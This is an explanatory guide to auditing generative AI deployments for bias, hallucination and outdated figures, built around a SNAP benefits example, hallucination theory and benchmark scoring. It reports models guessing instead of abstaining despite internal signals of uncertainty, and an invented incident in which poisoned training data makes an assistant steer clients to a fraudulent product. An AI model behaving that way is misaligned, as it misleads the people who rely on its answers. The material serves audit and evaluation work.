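# Auditing generative AI deployments for bias, hallucination and outdated data

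## What is being audited, and what the three risks are

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code in response to a request in ordinary language. Organisations use it to answer customers, summarise records, screen job applicants and draft reports. In an audit, people who did not build the system examine in a structured way whether it does what the organisation intends and what the law requires.

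Three risks matter most when the product is text. *Bias* is a systematic difference in output that is tied to a group trait, such as gender or origin, and that the task does not justify. A *hallucination* is a plausible model statement that is false or unsupported by the model's source. An *outdated output* presents a statement that is no longer true as current. The last two definitions overlap because an outdated statement is also false. A false statement is best called outdated if it was once true of its subject, and a hallucination otherwise. Bias can occur alongside either.

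### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that when a setting called temperature is zero, the software picks the most probable token, at least in theory, and when it is above zero, the software draws one at random, weighted by probability.

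A low temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. Suppose a model is about to state an income limit, with a probability of 0.6 on this year's figure, 0.3 on last year's and 0.1 on various others. At a temperature of one, it gives a wrong figure in about four runs out of ten, while at zero it is right every time. If the probabilities for this year's and last year's figures were swapped, the model would give last year's figure every time at a temperature of zero.

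King (2024), in *A Guide to GenAI*, tells internal auditors that a language model has no database of facts to look up, only patterns from its training data, and that where those patterns are thin it produces whatever sounds plausible. The training data also has a cutoff, the date after which it contains little or nothing.

### What a deployment adds

Auditors usually examine a deployment rather than a model alone. A deployment is the model as an organisation uses it, with its instructions, document store, connected tools, users and reviewers. Bias, hallucination and outdated data can enter through these parts as well as through the model.

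The instructions are text that the organisation writes and the software places before each user's question. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) includes a set of instructions for an assistant on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Under these instructions, the model must act as a SNAP policy expert, use Indiana's policy manual as its primary source and include a disclaimer in answers about eligibility. The manual is an attached PDF, so it will be out of date once the policy changes unless someone replaces the file.

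Larger deployments use retrieval, which means they look up documents when a question arrives and give them to the model to answer from. Software cuts the documents into chunks, searches for chunks that resemble the question, ranks them again and passes the best ones to the model. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* and sorted its errors into sixteen types by stage. In one case, the search missed the right passage about typhoons because the chunk used "the country" where the question named the Philippines. A search of a benefits manual could fail in the same way if the software separates a table of dollar limits from the heading that gives the year. The documents themselves can also be biased or out of date, and King mentions a superseded policy left in the store by accident.

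Connected tools, such as a web search or an eligibility calculator, return results that the model uses in its answers, whether or not they are correct. Settings such as temperature change how much answers vary. The vendor can also replace the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) warn in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that vendors may do this without notice, so that the system that produced a harmful answer no longer exists by the time someone investigates. In the last step, a human reviewer may catch an error or approve it. A reviewer who checks some applicants' letters more carefully than others' adds another bias.

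Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test built on 459 SNAP scenarios, shows how much these parts matter. Bare models passed 28.2% of the grading criteria on average. They passed 32.7% with web search, 52.7% when they could ask the user follow-up questions, and 58.4% with both. A vendor's score for a bare model, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how a deployment will perform.

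### Who audits, and what they can see

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, list five kinds of auditor: internal teams, trusted third parties, regulators, outside researchers and civil society groups, and users. In practice, they differ mainly in their access to the system. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and its internal computations. Grey-box access lies between the two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, documentation and logs, and finds that outside evaluators of the leading models often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

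Vadlamani and colleagues credit internal teams with white-box access. That fits a company that builds its own model. An internal auditor at a benefits agency that rents one cannot open it, but can demand the instructions, the document store and the logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this position grey-box and consider it the most common. (*Frontier AI Auditing* would file the same logs under outside-the-box, so an audit plan does better to list the items it needs than to name a colour.)

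Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented incident investigated by three parties, each with different access. A financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm can show from its logs that a suspect entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour alone, which supports a conclusion of medium confidence. The regulator sees only outputs, learns that the model has since changed, and can conclude little about the cause. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that data and computing power matter as well as access, because auditors with more of them can test more widely and reach firmer findings.

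### Evidence, controls and what remains

Audit evidence is the information an auditor relies on for a conclusion. Auditors judge whether it is sufficient, relevant and reliable. For AI systems, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) counts test results, monitoring outputs, logs, data, documentation and deployment records as evidence. A control is a measure meant to prevent or catch an error. Inherent risk is the risk before accounting for controls, and residual risk is the risk that remains after them.

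If a model at a benefits office drafts 1,000 letters a month and 50 of them state a wrong income limit, the inherent risk is 5%. Caseworkers read every letter and correct 40 of the 50, so ten wrong letters still go out and the residual risk is 1%. The auditor has to establish that the caseworkers really catch 40. The manager's word is weak evidence. A log of how long each letter stays open is better evidence, and if the time is only four seconds, it suggests that the caseworkers are not checking properly. The best evidence comes from planting letters with known errors and counting the corrections. Whether ten wrong letters a month is tolerable depends on the use. Alexiou (2024), in *AI Risk and Mitigation*, observes that 99% accuracy may be inadequate in one application and 60% satisfactory in another.

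### One wrong income limit

In November 2026, a benefits assistant tells a single applicant in Ohio that the federal SNAP limit on gross monthly income is $1,696. (The case is hypothetical, but the figures are real.) The correct limit is $1,729, according to *SNAP* (2026), the US Department of Agriculture's memorandum on the limits in force from 1 October. An applicant with $1,710 a month before deductions passes the federal test, but the assistant's answer would imply that they fail it.

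The $1,696 limit was correct under USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Income Eligibility Standards*, which applied until 30 September 2026, so the output is outdated. An answer of $1,330 would have been a current figure for the wrong quantity, income after deductions, and $2,162 would have been Alaska's limit. A number looks purely invented only if it fits no year, place or type of household, and the auditor needs a long list of past and present values to establish that.

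*Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) shows how considering too few explanations for an error can inflate the count of one type. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without retrieval, for three income limits in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., and ran each question twice. Counting every wrong answer that matched another state's value as a mix-up between states gave 37 repeatable mix-ups for Claude and 47 for GPT. After Feng excluded answers that also matched the state's own earlier values or alternative ways of stating its limit, 10 remained for Claude and 25 for GPT. For example, Claude's figure for parents in Oklahoma, 41% of the poverty level, is Iowa's current standard but also Oklahoma's own from 2018, so the match with Iowa suggests a mix-up between states but does not prove one.

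To check whether the retrieved document contains the correct figure, the auditor needs a record of the exact text the model received. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say this text is usually lost after the request unless the system saves it. If the text contains $1,696, the document store holds an old table. If it contains $1,729, the model had the right figure and did not use it. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) attributes an error to the model's reasoning if the retrieved evidence was sufficient, and to retrieval if it was not. That division is too coarse for an auditor because the search may have worked perfectly on bad documents, a class of fault that Leung and colleagues leave out of their sixteen classes. Even official pages can contain such errors. USDA's web table lists Hawaii's maximum shelter deduction as $1,306, but its memorandum lists it as $1,036. At least one of these figures is wrong, and an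 assistant could copy it accurately from the source.

In a paired test for bias, the auditor sends the same input twice, changing only one group marker, such as the applicant's name, and compares the outputs. Each version has to run many times because answers vary even when the input stays the same. If applicants called Fatima mostly get $1,696 and applicants called Daniel mostly get $1,729, the deployment is biased as well as outdated.

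A model can give the same answer when a test swaps only names and still be biased by how people write. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, placed real conversations, by people of known gender and ethnicity, before benefits questions that contained all the relevant facts. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, two openly available models, were both less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified. Because the questions were identical, the difference came from the earlier conversations, in which some users may have stated their identity outright. These models are older, but name-only tests still have this limitation.

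The answers point to different repairs.

| What the auditor finds | Likely cause | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| The old figure is in the retrieved text | Old table in the document store | Replace it, and make someone responsible for doing so each October |
| The current figure is in the store but not in the retrieved text | Failed search | Cut the documents differently or adjust the search |
| The current figure is in the retrieved text but not in the answer | Model did not use its source | Change the instructions or the model; check figures against the source |
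| No relevant text, and the figure was once true | Recall from training data | Supply the current table |
| No relevant text, and the figure was never true | Invention | Supply the table; require abstention (declining to answer) where there is none |
| Answers differ between paired inputs over many runs | Bias in the model, instructions or documents | Find which part responds to the marker, and remove the marker where the task allows |

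Supplying the table often takes little work. The software company Propel notes in *Building a SNAP LLM Eval Part 2* that an advice tool can still be built on a model with outdated income limits if the tool gives the model the current ones.

A wrong answer can have more than one cause, or fall under more than one of the three risks. If the document store holds last year's table and the model's training data also favours last year's figure, deleting the table won't change the answer. If the office updated its English table but not its Spanish one, Spanish-speaking applicants get the old limit, which is both an outdated output and a bias. Replacing the Spanish table fixes both problems, but instructing the model to treat all applicants equally doesn't, because the old limit is still in the table.

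The cause of an error is hard to identify even in controlled experiments. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults at known steps in systems that search several times before answering. When they altered a fact at the second step, a model reading the log identified the right step in 49% of 51 failed runs. Repairing one step at a time and forcing a new answer identified it in 59%, but the difference could be due to chance. Both methods used the correct answer, which an auditor may not have. A cause inferred from a log is a hypothesis until someone changes the suspected part, reruns the question several times and sees the error disappear.

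### Why ordinary software testing falls short

A conventional software test checks whether a program returns the expected output for a fixed input. A program that passes will keep passing unless somebody changes it.

A language model can give different outputs for the same input. In Feng's study the two runs agreed on 93% of items for GPT, at temperature zero, and on only 77% for Claude, at its default setting. Even temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different texts, because servers process requests in batches and the batching affects the arithmetic. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs of the small model gpt-4o-mini at temperature zero, and in 57% when the prompt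 varied slightly. Much of this variation is harmless rewording, but a change in the income limit would matter to an auditor. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that computing noise hardly matters for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but matters a good deal between 0.2 and 0.8. Questions on which the first few runs disagree deserve the most repeats. A single correct answer shows only that the deployment can get the question right, so the auditor needs to know how often it does at the settings that real users get.

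The expected output can also become outdated. In Propel's *Building a SNAP LLM Eval Part 1*, the sample test uses $292 as the correct answer for the maximum SNAP benefit for one person. The maximum is now $306, so an assistant that gave the current figure would fail. COSO, a body sponsored by US accounting and auditing associations, advises organisations in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) to treat outputs as claims to validate. The answer key needs to be validated too.

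Some questions have no single right answer to put in the answer key. For example, a flat yes or no to whether SNAP limits an applicant's assets would mislead some people. Federal rules set a limit, but Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* counts 37 states, plus Washington, D.C., that waive it for most applicants and 13 that apply it.

People can disagree about which standard to use when judging bias. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black and white defendants as likely to reoffend at different rates, and called it discriminatory. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending in each group. Both sides used the same data, so an auditor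 who has not chosen a criterion before testing could defend either conclusion.

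## Theory: why models produce biased, false and outdated output

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting base model to follow instructions and state fewer falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucination to both stages. It argues that pretraining leads to some false statements even if every training document is true, and that many survive post-training because the usual tests reward guessing. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

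Bias and outdated output have a simpler explanation than false statements do. It starts with how often different statements appear in the training text.

### From misclassified texts to false ones

Kalai and colleagues start with a set of plausible texts, some valid and the rest errors, and assume that the training documents are all valid. They then define a classification task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels each item as valid or not. Half of the items come from the same source as the training documents, and the other half are random errors.

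Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. If |E| is the number of possible errors, a text counts as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The theorem links the model's mistakes on this task to the falsehoods it generates:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is an error. The misclassification rate is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model labels wrongly. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold with those texts' actual share of the training source.

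For example, a set of statements about people's birthdays might contain one right date and 364 wrong ones for each person. If the model mislabels 10% of these statements and δ is 0.02, its generative error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.02, or about 17.7%.

The factor of two comes from the design of the task. A model can misclassify by accepting an error, which means giving it a probability above 1/|E|. That error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the task, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the task. A model can also misclassify by rejecting valid texts. Suppose the rejected texts make up 12% of the training source, and therefore 6% of the task. If δ is zero, texts below the threshold also make up 12% of the model's output. There are few valid texts, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they can account for very little of that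 12%, and the rest must be errors.

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training would not yet have reached an optimum. Post-training does not tend to keep δ small. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model was less so.

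Kalai and colleagues remark that an auditor can "trivially" estimate δ by comparing training samples with texts the model generates. This is easy with the training samples and the model's probabilities, but an internal auditor at an agency that rents its model usually has neither.

### Facts that appear once

A model can learn spelling rules from examples, but it cannot infer one person's birthday from other people's, because birthdays follow no pattern. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

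Suppose a training set has 1,000 statements about birthdays. Of these, 800 repeat the birthdays of 50 celebrities, and the other 200 are each about a person who appears nowhere else. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements about people who appear only once, is 20%. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about somebody new. A model that produces birthdays for people outside its training set as often as the source does will therefore be wrong about 20% of the time, since a random date is right only once in 365.

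The theorem holds even for a model that gets every one-off fact right. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) constructs a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and picks at random for everyone else. In the birthday example, its error rate would be about 19.9%, with all the errors on people missing from the training data. The one-offs indicate how much is missing.

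The full bound also subtracts a term for sampling error, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples this term is about 2.4, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 7.7% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. Kalai and colleagues' figure of 20% is an approximation for very large training sets.

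Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between one-off facts and hallucination on models small enough to control completely. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often facts repeated. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This increase fits the theory, but its size varied with the model and the data, and Miao and Kearns advise against using the bound to predict hallucination rates. They also fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. In one case, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40% but worsened calibration. The journal's two named reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who devised the original bound, so the study is not a fully independent check.

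The singleton bound gives little reason to expect invented values for the federal SNAP income limit, which appears on many web pages, but good reason to expect them for the holiday closing time of one county office, which may appear on a single page or none. A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the theory without questions or abstention, Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out that most academic publications are mentioned repeatedly online, yet models were notorious for inventing references. They suggest limited model capacity as one explanation. Kalai and colleagues give another example of a poor model. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the question contained the word itself. A related model that spelled out the word first could count them.

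### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% confident in an answer, its expected score is 0.3 points for guessing and zero for abstaining. Guessing has the higher expected score even at 1% confidence.

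With a penalty of L points for each wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if p exceeds L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess at 30% confidence | Score for abstaining | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 50% |
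| 3 | −1.8 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 0 | 90% |

(The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its instructions could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations. The choice of scoring can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher. If each correct answer earns one point and each error loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with −4.8 points per 100 questions compared with −56.2 for o4-mini.

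Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on four leading models of early 2026, in which each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Errors fell, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would reject the remedy. When the questions stated how the test would score errors and abstentions, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty tested. Without it, all four models scored below zero at error penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than never answering.

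This experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise a useful remedy, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers trying to raise those scores. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

There is separate evidence that models answer when they have some indication that they shouldn't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten small open models just before they produced the first word of a reply. They compared each model's score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an abstention. The gap was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, so the models carried a signal that something was missing. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, with a high of 41% in one model.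 A small program that read the internal components behind this choice made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often. At least some hallucinations therefore occur because a model fails to use a warning signal it already contains.

An organisation can create the same incentive to guess in its own deployment. If a benefits office judges its assistant by the share of questions it resolves without a caseworker, whoever adjusts the instructions has a reason to remove the option of answering "I don't know". An auditor should ask for the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and for the target the team is trying to meet.

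### How skewed text becomes skewed output

The Is-It-Valid theorem doesn't cover bias. A sentence that calls a nurse "she" is valid text, so a model that never calls a nurse "he" could have an error rate of zero, and its bias would be visible only across many outputs.

Suppose 85% of the relevant training sentences refer to a nurse as "she" and 15% as "he", and the model has learned these proportions exactly. At a temperature of one, the model writes "she" 85% of the time. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word, so the model writes "she" every time. Temperatures between zero and one also exaggerate the majority, because the software raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "she" is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or 97%.

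Accuracy scoring favours models that exaggerate a gender imbalance. If 85% of the nurses in a test are women and nothing else in the text indicates gender, a model that always writes "she" is right 85% of the time, although it is wrong about every man. A model that matches the proportions by writing "she" at random 85% of the time is right only 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Using the nurse's name would avoid the problem, but a test that expects a pronoun gives no credit for it.

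Rewarding models for guessing can also make them produce stereotyped answers. Kalai and colleagues cite a question from BBQ, a bias benchmark, in which a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that guesses has little to draw on except associations in its training text.

The nurse example is arithmetic. The 85% doesn't predict what any product will do, because post-training can move the probabilities in either direction and a real prompt contains other cues. Experiments that change only the person described can measure how a product behaves.

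The same arithmetic applies to a rule that changed last year. If nine in ten documents still list the old SNAP limit of $1,696 and the tenth lists the new limit of $1,729, a model that has learned these proportions outputs the old limit 90% of the time at a temperature of one and every time at a temperature of zero.

A model may still give an old limit even if its training cutoff is later than the rule change, because pages with the old limit can outnumber pages with the new one. Suppose 900 pages give the old limit when the new one takes effect in October, and 100 pages with the new limit appear each month. After one month, 90% of the pages still give the old limit. The new limit takes nine months to appear on as many pages as the old one, and three months later the limit changes again. This calculation assumes that nobody deletes old pages and that the model treats all pages equally. It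 also ignores dates. If both the pages and the user's question name the fiscal year, the model may match the right limit to the right year. An auditor can test this by asking the question with and without the year and comparing the answers.

Controls that rely on the model's uncertainty also miss outdated facts. A rule to abstain below 75% confidence does not block the old limit, because the model assigns it 90%. Having the model answer twice and abstain when the answers differ is no better. At a temperature of one, both answers give the old limit in 81% of cases and the new limit in 1%, and they differ in the other 18%. Almost 99% of the answers that pass this check are therefore outdated.

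The theorems don't cover errors from outdated training data. Kalai and Vempala assume a world that never changes, and they list such data as a separate cause of false statements. An auditor who worked only from the singleton rate would give the income limit a low priority because it appears on many pages, but if most of those pages are old, they are the source of the error.

### Is hallucination mathematically unavoidable?

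The claim that every model must hallucinate often rests on a proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). The proof uses diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's technique for comparing infinite sets. It numbers all models and all possible questions, then defines the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument and extends it to show that each model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

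The logic is sound, but the "truth" in the proof is a function built to contradict the models. The proof gives no reason to think that the SNAP rules are such a function.

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions without being wrong often. For example, a model that fails on every question longer than a million words fails on infinitely many questions, but no benefits applicant will ever ask one of them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of the impossibility result, but argues that the probability of hallucination can still be negligible. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) explains that this requires enough good training data, suitable algorithms, and future questions that resemble past ones.

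Xu also objects that the 2024 proof treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues use abstention to construct a counterexample. A program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator never hallucinates if it answers what it has stored, does the sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. By their theorem, a language model that never errs must have a large δ wherever the facts are unlearnable. A large δ is unlikely after pretraining but possible after post-training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, Vempala said that nothing in principle stops post-training from reducing hallucination to zero.

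They have proved that a calibrated base model must make errors about facts it had no way to learn, even if it can abstain and its training data includes abstentions. A system can avoid those errors by giving up calibration, for example by abstaining more often than abstentions occur in its training text.

*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that, in formal mathematics, a program that is never wrong must abstain on some questions that have a definite answer. This is because no program can answer "yes" to every statement that the usual axioms of arithmetic can prove and "no" to every statement they can refute, even if it may abstain on everything else. Imamura notes that this limit disappears in simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition only, and that the result gives no estimate of real hallucination rates. Comparing an applicant's income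 with a table is simpler still, so the theorem is no excuse for a wrong answer there.

Xu nevertheless argues that hallucination is in some sense inevitable. An intelligent system must handle situations its past experience doesn't cover, and any generalisation from that experience may fail. A system that abstained on everything new would be useless. For example, it couldn't work out 1 × 2 from the rule that doubling a number means adding it to itself. This argument is convincing for a general assistant that takes any question, but less so for a deployment that answers a narrow range of questions from a maintained source.

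Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, because software could check each answer against the document and discard those that fail. Xu replies that a second model trained to detect errors also has to generalise, and will make mistakes of its own. Which of them is right depends on what is being checked. Software can compare a dollar amount in a letter with a table exactly, without learned judgement, but Xu's objection holds for checking whether a summary fairly represents a forty-page case file, because that requires judgement. Kalai and colleagues add that when a model's search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess.

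*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) presents its own impossibility theorem. It also discusses an earlier argument that no model can reliably detect its own hallucinations, which it interprets as a claim that checking every fact in real time is impractical. An auditor can accept that claim and still reject an unchecked income limit, because a benefits office has only a few dozen figures to check.

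None of the counterexamples is a working general assistant. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, still calls hallucination a fundamental challenge for all large language models. If a vendor tells an auditor that some hallucination is inevitable, it is useful to ask which questions the system could have declined to answer or looked up, and why it didn't.

### What an auditor can take from theory

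Theory helps an auditor choose test questions. An auditor testing a benefits assistant should ask about facts that few documents mention, such as one office's opening hours, and about rules that changed recently. The auditor should also ask questions that nobody could answer from the information given, where the correct response is to abstain or ask for more. To test for bias, the auditor can look for roles and situations in which the training text probably favours one group, and check whether the deployment fills in details that the user never supplied.

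Theory can't predict a deployment's error rate. Applying the bounds requires knowing the model's δ, which post-training can increase by an unknown amount. With a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of 0.25, the lower bound falls below zero and so allows any error rate. Outsiders rarely know the singleton rate either, and users' questions may differ greatly from the training text. The documents, tools and reviewers around the model also change the error rate.

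A test that concentrates on likely failures also needs reweighting before its overall error rate is reported. Suppose half of an auditor's questions concern recently changed rules, and the assistant gets 30% of those wrong but only 2% of the others. The raw error rate is 16%. If changed rules account for only 5% of applicants' questions, the error rate for applicants is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2%, or 3.4%. The auditor should report the 30% as well, because applicants affected by a rule change face that risk.

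## Benchmarks of false output and how to read them

A hallucination benchmark is a fixed set of questions that testers put to many models in the same way to compare them. The testers collect questions whose answers they know, write instructions for the models, grade the responses and calculate a hallucination rate from the grades. They usually have a second model do the grading, and it makes errors too. A different choice at any of these steps can change the rate by more than the gap between two competing models.

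### Recall and faithfulness

In a recall test, the model answers a question without documents, and testers compare its answer with the truth. In a faithfulness test, the model gets a document, and testers check whether its answer contains anything the document doesn't support. An answer can pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, a benefits assistant might receive last year's SNAP table, which lists $1,696, when the current figure is $1,729. An answer of $1,696 would be faithful to the table but wrong, while the correct answer, given from memory, would fail the faithfulness test because the table doesn't support it.

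The software company Vectara runs a well-known faithfulness test, in which models summarise documents and a detector model scores whether each summary sticks to its document. The lowest hallucination rate on 16 October 2025 was 0.6%, for AntGroup's Finix S1-32B, followed by 0.7% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. Vectara had moved to a new dataset by May 2026, according to CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026), so those figures aren't comparable with newer ones. A low rate also doesn't rule out omissions, since a summary of a benefits letter can leave out the appeal deadline and still be faithful.

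Some current tests require an answer to be both complete and faithful, but they differ in what the grader receives. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, runs three of them. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which has 120 private legal tasks, any material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero, even if the work meets every other criterion. In MLCR-AA, which uses long medical records, a majority of three automated judges must find the answer complete and free of claims that contradict the record, so a claim the record doesn't address could pass. In GDP.pdf, the judge receives the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the source document. For example, if an answer states the right income limit but invents a filing deadline, the judge will miss the invented deadline unless a criterion happens to cover it.

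### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built the first version of AA-Omniscience, a recall test, at Artificial Analysis. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote questions from authoritative sources, then removed or rewrote the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The developers also tried the questions on leading models to keep the set difficult.

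The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics. Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. Most models scored lower as a result, although the models had not changed.

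The models get no tools or documents. In the 2025 version, their instructions were to give just the answer, and to say so if they didn't know it. A grader then puts each response into one of four classes. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model says it isn't certain, its response is classed as not attempted.

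Artificial Analysis calculates three measures from these classes:

accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The third formula leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so the rate is not the share of answers that are false.

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of responses not marked correct that were wrong answers, which here is 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. Because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

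Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its accuracy was well below Fable's. Fable 5.2 had the three best net scores, at different effort settings, and the third was 64, so Carbon scored at most 64. That limits Carbon's accuracy to about 65%, though it could be much lower. At 65% accuracy, Carbon would give wrong answers to 4% of the remaining 35% of questions, or 1.4% of all questions, for a net score of 63.6.

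| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, if its accuracy were 65% | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12% | 1.4% | How often a person asking such questions gets a wrong answer |
| Correct and wrong answers only | 13% | 2% | How often a definite answer is wrong |
| All responses that were not correct | 57% | 4% | How often the model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly |

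The 57% cannot be a share of all questions, because Fable answered 79% of them correctly and the two figures add up to more than 100%. The same addition is a quick check on a vendor's slide.

Carbon has a lower rate of wrong answers whichever denominator is used, but it also leaves more questions without a correct answer. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Net score treats one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer. If a benefits office thinks a wrong income limit does twice as much harm as a right one does good, Fable's total is 79 − 24, or 55, and Carbon's is 65 − 2.8, or about 62. If Carbon's accuracy were only 50%, its total would be 46 and Fable would lead again, so the hallucination rate alone isn't enough to choose between them.

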